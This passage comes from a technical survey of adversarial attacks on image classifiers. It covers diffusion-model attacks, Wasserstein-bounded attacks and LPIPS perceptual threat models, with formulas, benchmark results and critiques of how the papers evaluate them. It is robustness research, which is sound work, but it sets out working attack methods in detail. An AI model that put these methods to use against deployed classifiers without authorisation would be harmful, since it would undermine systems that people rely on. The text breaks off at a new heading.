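A GAN turns a latent code into an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over 50 or more steps. An attacker can therefore change the starting noise, any denoising step, or both. Diffusion models also work better on varied photographs such as those in ImageNet, where GAN attacks tend to produce poor images.

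### Denoising, guidance and inversion

To train a diffusion model, developers mix real images with increasing amounts of random noise. At step t, the noisy image is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the real image, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 by the last step, T. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean image, x̂₀.

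Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5, its noise is −1 and ᾱₜ is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate is (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5, the original value.

The estimate is rough when an image is mostly noise, so the model generates an image in small steps. It starts from pure noise, x_T, and moves to a slightly cleaner image at each step. Many versions add some fresh noise along the way. DDIM can leave it out, in which case the same starting noise always produces the same image.

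Guidance steers the process towards a label or a written prompt. Classifier guidance shifts each step using the gradient of a classifier's score for the wanted class. Classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion model with the prompt and with an empty prompt, then amplifies the difference between the two noise predictions. If the predicted noise for one number is 0.2 with the prompt and 0.1 without it, a guidance weight of 7.5 gives 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.85.

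To edit a photograph this way, an attacker needs starting noise that would produce it. Inversion finds this noise by running the DDIM steps backwards. Each backward step introduces a small error, and strong guidance magnifies these errors. One remedy adjusts the numbers that represent the empty prompt until denoising reproduces the photograph.

### Adding classifier gradients at each step

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, generate a new image of class y that the target classifier should assign to another class, yₐ. After each ordinary step towards class y, the attacker changes the image to

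xₜ₋₁* = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁)

where f(yₐ | ·) is the probability the classifier gives to yₐ, σₜ is the noise level at that step and s sets the strength of the attack.

The early changes achieve little because the classifier can't recognise anything in a very noisy image. AdvDiff therefore also uses the finished image, x₀. It adjusts the starting noise and generates the image again:

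x_T ← x_T + σ̄_T² · a · ∇ log f(yₐ | x₀)

Here a is a second strength setting. On ImageNet, the team ran five rounds of this.

With white-box access, AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time against a ResNet-50 and 99.3% against an adversarially trained one. PGD also reached 99.8% against the first network, but only 56.9% against the second. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model, reduced PGD's success rate to 51.2% but AdvDiff's only to 98.1%. This may be because AdvDiff's images already resemble a diffusion model's output.

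AdvDiff did much worse on networks it had not used to generate the images. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 20.5% of the time, Inception-v3 10.9% and DenseNet-121 35.8%. The rates for PGD, an ordinary pixel-noise attack, were 31.2%, 14.7% and 36.0%, so AdvDiff transferred no better.

Diffusion attacks, like GAN attacks, may produce images that don't show the class the attacker requested. Dai and colleagues argue that this rarely happens with AdvDiff, citing the Inception score, which fell by 10% under their attack and by 48% under Song and colleagues' search with a large GAN. But that score is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes, even if those classes aren't the requested ones. The score could stay high if an attack turned a mushroom into a clear picture of something else.

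Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser* (2023), run a short PGD attack after each denoising step. PGD must stay within an L2 ball around the denoised image, and the ball shrinks as the noise does. To edit an existing photograph, the attacker then mixes two images:

xₜ₋₁ = m · (photograph with added noise) + (1 − m) · (attacked image)

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0.9, 90% of the new value comes from the photograph. The mask should be high on the main object, so most of the change falls on the background.

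The mask comes from Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that most influence the classifier's score for the correct class. These regions need not contain the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the mask protects the water and the attack can alter the boat. A tester should check some of the masks or draw them by hand.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AdvDiffuser reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks to between 0.2% and 0.6%. Two versions of an attack that won a 2021 competition reduced it to between 1.0% and 5.6%. AdvDiffuser's images were also closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the other attack. All the attacks were white-box.

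The paper also labels its CIFAR-10 results as attack success rates, but they make sense only as the classifier's remaining accuracy. Otherwise, the attack would have succeeded on just 0.27% of images against an undefended network. For generated faces, the paper compares a success rate of 99.1% for AdvDiffuser with 91.1% for Song and colleagues' GAN attack. The 91.1% matches the share of faces that workers in Song and colleagues' study gave the intended label. If the paper took it from there, it is not an attack success rate and can't be compared with the 99.1%.

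### Changing the noise behind a photograph

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, introduced, leaves the denoising steps alone and changes only the starting noise. It uses Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image. A captioning network first describes the photograph, and inversion finds its starting noise, z_T. The attacker then looks for the change δ that maximises

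L_ce(Ω(z_T + δ), y) − β · L_mse(Ω(z_T + δ), z₀)

with no number in δ larger than 0.1. Ω is the whole denoising process of 50 steps. L_ce is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability, and L_mse is the mean squared difference from the original, z₀. The weight β is 0.1. The attack therefore has an L∞ budget, but it applies to the starting noise, where a small change can alter shape, texture and colour together.

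Computing the exact gradient through 50 denoising steps takes too much memory. If the attacker treats the predicted noise as fixed, the formula for xₜ implies that the final image changes by 1/√ᾱ_T times any change in the starting noise. For Stable Diffusion, this factor is about 14.6. Chen, Li and colleagues replace the exact gradient with this constant and call the shortcut a skip gradient.

The constant's value doesn't matter, because the attack rescales each gradient and later keeps only the signs. In effect, ACA takes the gradient at the finished image and applies it directly to the starting noise, as if each number in the noise controlled only the matching number in the result. This approximation is crude, but the attack still made a ResNet-50 misclassify 88.3% of images.

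ACA's advantage is in transferring to other networks. Its images made against the ResNet-50 fooled nine others 59% of the time on average, compared with 42% for NCF, the strongest of the colour attacks in the same test. The gap was widest on some vision transformers, such as Swin-B, where ACA succeeded 52% of the time and NCF 20%.

These rates include the photographs that the networks misclassified without any attack, about 7% on average. When the team inverted and regenerated each photograph without attacking it, the error rate stayed close to that 7%, so reconstruction alone caused few errors. ACA takes about 125 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 10 for NCF.

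### Sampling from a product of two densities

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2024), treat an attack as drawing an image at random from a distribution that favours successful adversarial examples:

p_adv(x | x_ori, y_tar) ∝ p_vic(x | y_tar) · p_dis(x | x_ori)

The first factor, p_vic, is proportional to exp(−c · f(x, y_tar)), where f is the classifier's loss for the target class. It is large for images that the classifier assigns to that class. The second factor, p_dis, is large for images close in meaning to the source, x_ori. The constant c sets how much fooling the classifier matters. (One formula in the paper leaves out the minus sign, which would reward images that don't fool the classifier.)

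The invented numbers below show why the two factors are multiplied:

| Candidate image | p_vic | p_dis | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source, a hamster, unaltered | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| A photograph of the target class | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The hamster with altered fur and bedding | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0600 |

If these were the only possible images, the attack would produce the altered hamster about 90% of the time, because a product is large only if neither factor is very small. Adding the factors instead would favour the photograph of the target class, which is not an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly.

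Older attacks are the special case in which p_dis is proportional to exp(−D), where D measures the distance from the source. The logarithm of the product is then −c · f − D plus a constant, and maximising it means searching for a small change that fools the classifier. When D is the squared L2 distance, p_dis is a normal distribution centred on the source. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace this distribution with a generative model, so that an image counts as close if it is a likely variation of the source under the model.

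For MNIST, they trained this model on rotated, shifted and distorted copies of a single digit. The tester chooses the copies and so specifies which changes preserve the label. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion model on one photograph. Every source image needs its own model, which makes the attack slow.

To sample from the product, the attacker shifts the average result of each denoising step from μ(xₜ) to

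μ(xₜ) + (c / T) · Σ(xₜ) · g, where g = −∇ f(x̂₀, y_tar)

Σ(xₜ) is the variance of the step. The shift resembles AdvDiff's, but here the classifier takes x̂₀, the current estimate of the finished image, as input instead of the noisy image.

In the MNIST test, the team adjusted each attack until about 90% of its images kept their original digit, according to five annotators. Their attack succeeded on all 1,800 images against an adversarially trained network, while PGD, stAdv and a version with a normal distribution succeeded on 25% to 30%. The perfect score was guaranteed because the team discarded samples that didn't fool the network. This filtering probably also helped on unseen networks, such as a certified defence on which their attack succeeded 39% of the time and the others 11% to 21%.

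The table compares the ImageNet results with those for ACA. Both teams made their images to fool a ResNet-50, and both also tested NCF. The figures are the percentage of images each network misclassified.

| Network | NCF, in the ACA paper | ACA | NCF, in the product paper | Product, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 91 | 88 | 94 | 91 |
| ResNet-152 | 61 | 62 | 72 | 67 |
| DenseNet-161 | 49 | 62 | 64 | 55 |
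| Inception-v3 | 34 | 62 | 72 | 67 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 32 | 60 | 73 | 66 |

Success rates from two papers are hard to compare unless both include the same baseline. NCF fooled EfficientNet-B7 32% of the time in one paper and 73% in the other. The teams used different photographs, and other settings may have differed. ACA's 60% on that network was nearly double NCF's rate in the same paper, while the product attack's 66% was below NCF's 73%. The product attack's higher rate therefore doesn't show that it transfers better than ACA.

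Raising c from 5 to 20 increased the average success rate from 52% to 60% on eight unseen networks, three of them adversarially trained, but also made the edits easier for people to spot.

*DiffAdvMAP* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) uses a related formulation in which the diffusion model supplies the prior, the probability that an image is a natural one. The attack samples images that are likely under this prior, subject to an adversarial constraint, which requires the image to fool the classifier, and a reconstruction constraint, which adapts the attack to different scenarios. The paper reports a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transfer on ImageNet than earlier unrestricted attacks, though this does not necessarily mean a higher success rate.

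### Replacing the source image with a concept

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, keep the product but replace the single source image with a set of images of one concept, C_ori:

p_adv(x | C_ori, y_tar) ∝ p_vic(x | y_tar) · p_dis(x | C_ori)

One of their concepts is a particular corgi puppy with long ears and a lighter left cheek. They began with five or six photographs of each object and used Stable Diffusion XL, with prompts written by GPT-4o, to make 30 more in new poses and places. They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on the enlarged set to obtain p_dis. If the set contains only one image, the attack is the same as the earlier one.

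When an attack starts from a concept instead of a single photograph, the result no longer has to stay close to one image. It has to show the same puppy, but the pose, viewpoint and background can all change. Comparing the result with one original is therefore not enough, and a judge needs to know what distinguishes this puppy from others. An ImageNet label names only the breed, so an image of a different corgi may still have the right label even though it has lost the concept.

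An unusual pose or background can also make a classifier err without any attack. To measure how often this happens, a tester can generate images from p_dis alone by setting c to 0 and report the classifier's error rate on them.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues argue that using a concept makes the attack easier because a broader p_dis overlaps more with p_vic. They prove that broadening p_dis brings it closer to p_vic, under a condition they expect to always hold. The proof doesn't depend on what the additional images show. A p_dis that also covered other breeds would be broader too, so the theorem can't establish that the attack preserves the puppy.

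The evaluation covered 26 objects with 30 target classes each, or 780 images per attack. One baseline, DiffAttack, applies the classifier's gradient to a photograph's latent representation, as ACA does. The table shows how often each attack produced the chosen wrong class. On unseen networks, an attack counted as successful if that class was among the five highest-scoring classes, which is a much easier test.

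| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | Five unseen networks | Three unseen, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1% | 1% | 0–1% |
| ACA | 6% | 1–2% | 1% |
| DiffAttack | 84% | 2–8% | 2–3% |
| Product, one source image | 59% | 1–4% | 2% |
| Concept, cautious choice | 98% | 1–4% | 1–2% |
| Concept, aggressive choice | 98% | 4–12% | 4–6% |

An attack with a 98% white-box success rate succeeded at most 12% of the time on any unseen network, even under the easier test. ACA made a ResNet-50 misclassify 88% of images when any wrong label counted, but it rarely produced a specific wrong label.

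The white-box comparison also favours the concept attack. For both the concept and the single-image versions, the team drew ten samples and kept the best. If each sample had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 32% would produce a 98% success rate over ten draws, and about 9% would produce 59%. A fair comparison would give every attack the same number of attempts or the same computing time.

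The two concept rows differ in how the team chose among samples in which the target class ranked equally high. Under the cautious rule, they chose the sample with the lowest probability for that class, and under the aggressive rule, the one with the highest. The aggressive rule improved transfer but produced images less faithful to the concept. In a user study, the images' similarity to the original fell from 0.97 to 0.88.

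All the classifiers in this 2025 comparison date from 2020 or earlier.

### Faults in the images

A strong attack can redraw the object as the target class. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik explain that this is more likely with robust classifiers because their gradients point towards real features of the target class, so following them can change what the picture shows. When they sampled from p_vic alone for an adversarially trained MNIST network, they obtained clear digits of the target class. With a normal distribution as p_dis, their images showed traces of both the original and target digits. To limit such changes on MNIST, they used a loss like stAdv's, which stops raising the target class's score once it is the highest.

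ACA also changed the subject of some images. Chen, Li and colleagues suspect that this happened because the automatic captions described those photographs badly. A tester can check the captions before the attack and correct any that name the wrong object.

Diffusion models may also damage fine detail and lettering. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues noticed missing details in DiffAttack's images. They also left four of the 30 available objects out of their test, partly because text was difficult to generate. Their results may therefore not apply to packaging or road signs, where changing a letter can change the image's label.

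Automatic quality scores do not reliably detect these faults. ACA's images scored higher than the unaltered photographs on all five measures its paper used, including 5.54 against 5.15 on NIMA, although people in the later user study rated them low for similarity to the originals. Chen, Li and colleagues note that such measures are often trained on collections that include retouched photographs, so attractive edits may score well. The measures also don't compare an image with its original, so they can't show whether a sharp, well-lit image still contains the same object.

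## Bounding changes by Wasserstein distance

Diffusion attacks rely on a generative model to determine which images are close to the original. Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, measures closeness with a formula, as an Lp norm does, but it also accounts for where the pixels are. It treats brightness as mass and measures the least work needed to rearrange the mass of one image into that of another.

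### The cost of moving mass

A transport plan Π lists how much mass goes from each pixel i of image x to each pixel j of image z. Moving one unit from i to j costs Cᵢⱼ, usually the straight-line distance between them in pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(x, z) = min over Π of Σᵢ Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

No entry of Π may be negative. The mass leaving pixel i must add up to xᵢ, and the mass arriving at pixel j must add up to zⱼ.

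Moving the bright pixel in the row (0, 1, 0) one place to the right gives (0, 0, 1). Two pixels change by 1 each, so the L1 distance is 2. The Wasserstein distance is 1, because the change requires moving one unit of mass by one pixel. In a longer row, moving the bright pixel ten places would raise the Wasserstein distance to 10, while the L1 distance would still be 2.

No transport plan can turn (0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1), because the second image has more total mass. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), which introduced this threat model for images, therefore divides each image by its total mass so that its pixels add up to 1. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance the mass moves. A budget ε of 0.1 allows 10% of the mass to move one pixel, or 5% to move two.

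Dividing by the total also discards the image's overall brightness, since (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) become identical. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Hu, Salman and colleagues exploited this by dividing every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the darkened images, although each was at distance zero from its original. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the definition to require that the altered image have the same total mass as the original before normalisation, which the original attack had already ensured in practice. In *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Subramanyam instead uses unbalanced transport, which does not require the two totals to match.

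### Projecting onto the ball

The attack by Wong and colleagues is a form of PGD. It normalises the image and then repeats three steps:

1. Change every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Call the result w.
2. Look for the image z in the Wasserstein ball that is closest to w.
3. Convert z back to the original total mass and clip any pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1.

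The second step is difficult because the algorithm has to find a transport plan as well as an image. A single colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a full plan has more than a million entries. Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a 5 by 5 window around each pixel in the same colour channel, which leaves 25,600 entries per channel.

They also replaced the exact problem with an easier one, which minimises

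½ ‖w − z‖² + γ · Σᵢ Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

while keeping the cost of the plan from x to z within the budget. The second term, called entropy regularisation, favours plans that spread mass over many destinations. The best plan then has a simple form:

Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ · exp(−ψ · Cᵢⱼ)

The algorithm, the projected Sinkhorn iteration of the paper's title, uses one number aᵢ for each source pixel, one number bⱼ for each destination, and a single penalty ψ on distance, and updates them in turn. The a values make the outgoing mass match the original image, the b values bring z close to w, and a higher ψ makes long moves rarer.

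Wong and colleagues reported that the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3% with a budget of 0.1, and that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%. On MNIST, a later run with their settings reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% with a budget of 0.1 and to 40.1% with 0.5.

### How the approximation hid errors

Wu, Wang and Yu, who made that later run, tested the projection on its own in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They generated two random 20×20-pixel images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected the second onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the first. An exact projection would land on the edge of the ball, at 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn landed between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on γ. With a radius of 1, the second image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it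 closer, to between 0.356 and 0.555.

The entropy term causes this. If w is already inside the ball, the first term is smallest when z equals w. But the entropy term penalises plans that leave most of the mass in place, and it can easily outweigh the first term when w is close to the original. Each projection then pulls the image back towards the centre of the ball, so an attack that takes small steps makes little progress. A smaller γ reduces the error but also slows the algorithm and eventually causes numerical failures.

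On a batch of 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5, the altered images were only 0.11 from their originals on average. The attack was searching a much smaller ball than the one in the results table, which made the network's accuracy look higher.

### Two stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues searched over transport plans instead of images. The attacker looks for the plan that maximises the loss within the same budget, then adds up the mass arriving at each pixel to get the altered image.

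Their first method, dual projection, takes a gradient step on the plan and then finds the nearest plan within the budget. It enforces the budget through a penalty λ on transport distance. For a given λ, the problem splits into one small problem per source pixel, each with an exact solution. The algorithm raises λ if the resulting plan exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, halving the range of possible values each time.

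Suppose one pixel holds one unit of mass, which can stay put or move one pixel, and mass times distance moved is limited to 0.5. After the gradient step, the plan keeps 0.2 and moves 0.8, which exceeds the limit. With a penalty of λ on each unit moved, the nearest plan moves 0.8 − λ/2. A penalty of 1 reduces the amount moved to 0.3, which is lower than necessary, and a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 0.55, which is still too high. The search settles on a penalty of 0.6, where the plan moves exactly 0.5. In the experiments, about 15 halvings of the search interval were enough.

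The second method uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it finds the plan within the budget that best follows the gradient, and replaces part of the current plan with it. A mixture of two plans within the budget is also within the budget, so no projection is needed. The method still uses a little entropy regularisation, but each iteration takes a half to a third as long as one of dual projection.

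The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks. "Coarse" and "fine" are two values of γ, and "fine" is the smallest that ran without numerical failures at the budget shown. The ImageNet figures cover only 100 photographs.

| Dataset and budget | Unaltered | Sinkhorn, coarse | Sinkhorn, fine | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
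| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8% | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 72.0% | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10, dual projection did about as much damage with a budget of 0.005 as Wong and colleagues had reported with a budget of 0.1.

The approximation also affected how the attack's changes looked. Wong and colleagues noticed that the changes followed the shapes in the image, which seemed to suggest that the attack depended on the image's content. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect by increasing the entropy term. Each pixel then spreads its mass over its neighbours, which cancels out in flat areas but moves mass from bright to dark along edges. The stronger attacks changed only a few scattered pixels.

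### Pixels brighter than white

Moving mass can push a pixel's value above 1, the maximum an image file can store. On the same MNIST batch, dual projection produced values as high as 4.1. Clipping such values is harmless in an Lp attack because it brings the image closer to the original, but in a Wasserstein attack it removes mass, so the image's total mass no longer matches the original's. Hu and colleagues found that when a stronger attack used the full budget, clipping left images over budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%.

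They capped each pixel during the Sinkhorn projection, while Wu and colleagues corrected the plan once at the end of the attack. On MNIST, where many pixels are already white, the correction raised the network's accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4% at a budget of 0.1. Skipping it therefore makes the network look less robust than it is, whereas the Sinkhorn projection makes it look more robust.

The correction can also fail. On one adversarially trained network, accuracy under the corrected Frank–Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% with a budget of 0.1 to 39.6% with a budget of 0.5. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples at the larger budget.

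### Training on weak and strong attacks

Wu and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks. The table gives accuracy against the coarse version of projected Sinkhorn, with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues supplied the networks trained on that attack.

| Network | Unaltered | Sinkhorn, coarse | Dual projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 95.0% | 1.1% |
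| MNIST, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 95.8% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 81.5% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank–Wolfe | 82.6% | 81.8% | 56.8% |

Under projected Sinkhorn, the two MNIST networks looked equally robust. Under dual projection, the network trained on Sinkhorn attacks had 1.1% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary network in the previous table. The training made the network resistant to the weaker Sinkhorn attack but more vulnerable to dual projection. On CIFAR-10, the same training did improve robustness, but much less than the original test had suggested.

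Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They kept the Sinkhorn projection but took larger steps and used the size of each pixel's gradient as well as its sign. With a budget of about 0.26, these changes reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained by Wong and colleagues from 91% to 8%. The larger steps alone reduced it only to 69%.

Their attack may still have been well short of the worst case. It reduced accuracy to 39% with a budget of about 0.13, while dual projection reduced it to 1.1% with a smaller budget of 0.1. The two papers may not have tested exactly the same network, but the gap is large enough that a tester shouldn't rely on the improved Sinkhorn attack alone.

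*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a faster attack that searches over flows of mass and needs no Sinkhorn projection. In initial experiments, it took about 1/160 of the time per image that Wong and colleagues' attack did, but its changes were about 1.2 times larger. It could suit training or a quick first check better than a final measurement of robustness.

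### What a Wasserstein ball leaves out

Researchers often justify this threat model by noting that a slight shift or rotation has a small Wasserstein distance, but the budgets they use are even smaller. Shifting a digit one pixel across a black background moves all of its mass by one pixel, so the distance is exactly 1, twice the largest budget Wu and colleagues tested on MNIST. The one-pixel shift of the black and white grating also has a distance of 1.

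Photographs give a similar result. Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.8 after rotating CIFAR-10 images by 5 degrees. Even if that is a sum over three colour channels, the average per channel is more than 50 times the budget of 0.005. The 5 by 5 window also rules out shifts of more than two pixels, whatever the budget.

Unsurprisingly, then, training on Wasserstein attacks gives little protection against ordinary geometric changes. The table shows Hu and colleagues' results for fixed changes, with no search for the worst one.

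| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift of 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotation of 20 degrees | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |

The clearest benefit was on CIFAR-10 against blur, which spreads mass over neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the ball to smooth movements, in which nearby mass moves together, but imposing this limit directly makes the optimisation much harder. Flow attacks that only cap displacement also lack a smoothness limit.

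Colour changes fall outside the ball. Turning a red car blue would require moving mass from the red channel to the blue one, which isn't allowed in these attacks. Darkening a picture is also excluded, because it changes the total mass. Inside the ball, a small distance doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because the distance doesn't depend on meaning. Moving a given amount of mass by one pixel adds the same amount to the distance in a cloud as in the number on a speed-limit sign.

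The budget also depends on the background. Suppose a digit consists of 100 white pixels on a black background of 684. Shifting it by one pixel takes 100 units of transport, or 1 after division by the image's mass. In the negative, a black digit on white, the shift still takes 100 units, but the total mass is now 684, so the distance is about 0.15. People would consider the two shifts equally large. A budget chosen on MNIST therefore can't be carried over to scanned pages, even if they show the same digits.

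The computation grows quickly with image size, because the number of entries in a full plan is the square of the number of pixels. One 224 by 224 colour channel would need about 2.5 billion entries. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) used the Sinkhorn distance on MNIST but found it infeasible on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues made the computation feasible on ImageNet only by using the local window.

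### From single images to whole datasets

Research on Wasserstein balls around single images appears to have declined since these papers. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proposed a certified defence for them, and *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the attack to time series. Recent papers that use the same mathematics mostly address a different problem.

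*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) place the ball around the distribution of the data instead of around each image. The mass being moved is then probability, and the distance it moves is the distance between two whole images. With four images and a limit of 1, an ordinary attack may change each image by at most 1. A distributional attack only has to keep the average change within 1, so it may change one image by 4 and leave the others alone. The distance between images can be an ordinary Lp norm, in which case shifting an image by one pixel counts as the same distance as it would in an ordinary Lp attack.

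Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* for shifting the focus from individual samples to the distribution, because attacks on individual samples can miss structured effects across it. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise looks for one transport map that solves the attack problem for all training samples.

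Recent papers use image-level distances and the Frank–Wolfe method separately. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses the earth mover's distance between images, but searches for an image as far from the original as possible. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) returns to Lp balls. A recent claim of "Wasserstein robustness" may therefore not involve moving pixels at all, and readers have to check whether the ball surrounds an image or a dataset and how the paper measures the distance between two images.

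## Bounding changes by a learned perceptual distance

Unlike Wasserstein distance, which takes no account of what an image shows, a learned perceptual distance compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues used it to define a threat model meant to cover pixel noise, deformation and recolouring with a single bound.

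### From activations to a distance

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, and at every position it produces a list of numbers called activations. LPIPS turns these into a distance in three steps:

1. At each position, divide the activations by their L2 norm, so that every list has length 1.
2. Divide all the results in a layer by √(w · h), where w and h are the width and height of its grid. This stops large layers from dominating.
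3. Join the results from the chosen layers into one long vector, φ(x), and measure the Euclidean distance between the vectors of the two images:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Suppose one position has activations of (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Step 1 turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.08. If the layer has 10 by 10 positions and the activations match at every other position, LPIPS is √(0.08/100), or about 0.03. The same difference at all 100 positions gives about 0.28.

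Papers compute LPIPS in different ways, so two LPIPS figures are comparable only if the network, weights and formula are the same. Zhang's team weighted the activations using weights learned from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that adds up squared differences without taking the square root, so a distance of 0.5 under the formula above would become 0.25 even before any weighting.

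The neural perceptual threat model contains every image within a fixed LPIPS distance ε of the original. Laidlaw and colleagues intended it to approximate the set of images that people can't distinguish from the original, which is a stricter requirement than preserving the label.

### Two attacks inside the bound

Both attacks are designed to increase a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. Like ordinary PGD, the first attack, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), alternates between a step that raises this loss and a projection back into the ball. The step is harder to choose than in ordinary PGD because some pixel changes raise LPIPS much faster than others.

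PPGD treats φ as linear near the current image. A small change δ then changes φ by Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates at which each entry of φ responds to each pixel. The attack looks for the δ that raises the loss most while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ within a step size η. The best direction is

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

Suppose an image has two pixels that affect the loss equally, but changing the second one moves φ four times as far, in a perpendicular direction. With η = 0.1, changing both pixels by the same amount raises the loss by about 0.05. The best step changes the first pixel by 0.097 and the second by 0.006, and raises the loss by about 0.10.

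For a real image, J is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with five rounds of a standard method for solving linear equations. The projection is also approximate, and the method used affects the attack's strength. PPGD reduced one perceptually trained network's accuracy to 45.2% when it moved each image back in a straight line towards the original, and to 28.7% when it used Newton's method to look for a nearby point inside the ball.

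The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

L(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the image's distance beyond the bound. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a gradient search. If the image ends up outside the ball, LPA multiplies λ by 10 and searches again, for up to five runs in total. With a bound of 0.5, an image at a distance of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.002 in the first run and 20 in the fifth. If the final image is still outside the ball, LPA projects it back.

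Running five searches for every training image would be too slow, so Fast-LPA, the version for training, runs only one, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the projection. With ten steps, it needs 21 forward passes through the network and 11 backward passes to compute gradients, compared with 10 of each for PGD. Some of its images fall outside the ball, so it is unsuitable for measuring robust accuracy.

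### Which network measures the distance

LPIPS can use activations from the classifier under attack, in what Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack, or from a separate network. The choice has a large effect on the result. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, a perceptually trained ResNet-50 was 40% to 54% accurate under self-bounded LPA, depending on the projection, but 2% to 4% accurate when the distance was computed with AlexNet, an older and simpler network. The bound was 0.25 for the self-bounded attack and 0.5 for the AlexNet one, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large.

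A self-bounded test also uses a different ball for every classifier, so its results can't be used to rank classifiers. The team therefore used AlexNet to measure distance in all their main evaluations. In training, where no ranking is needed, they tried both AlexNet and self-bounded distances. In self-bounded training, the distance changes as the classifier learns.

### Comparing LPIPS with what people notice

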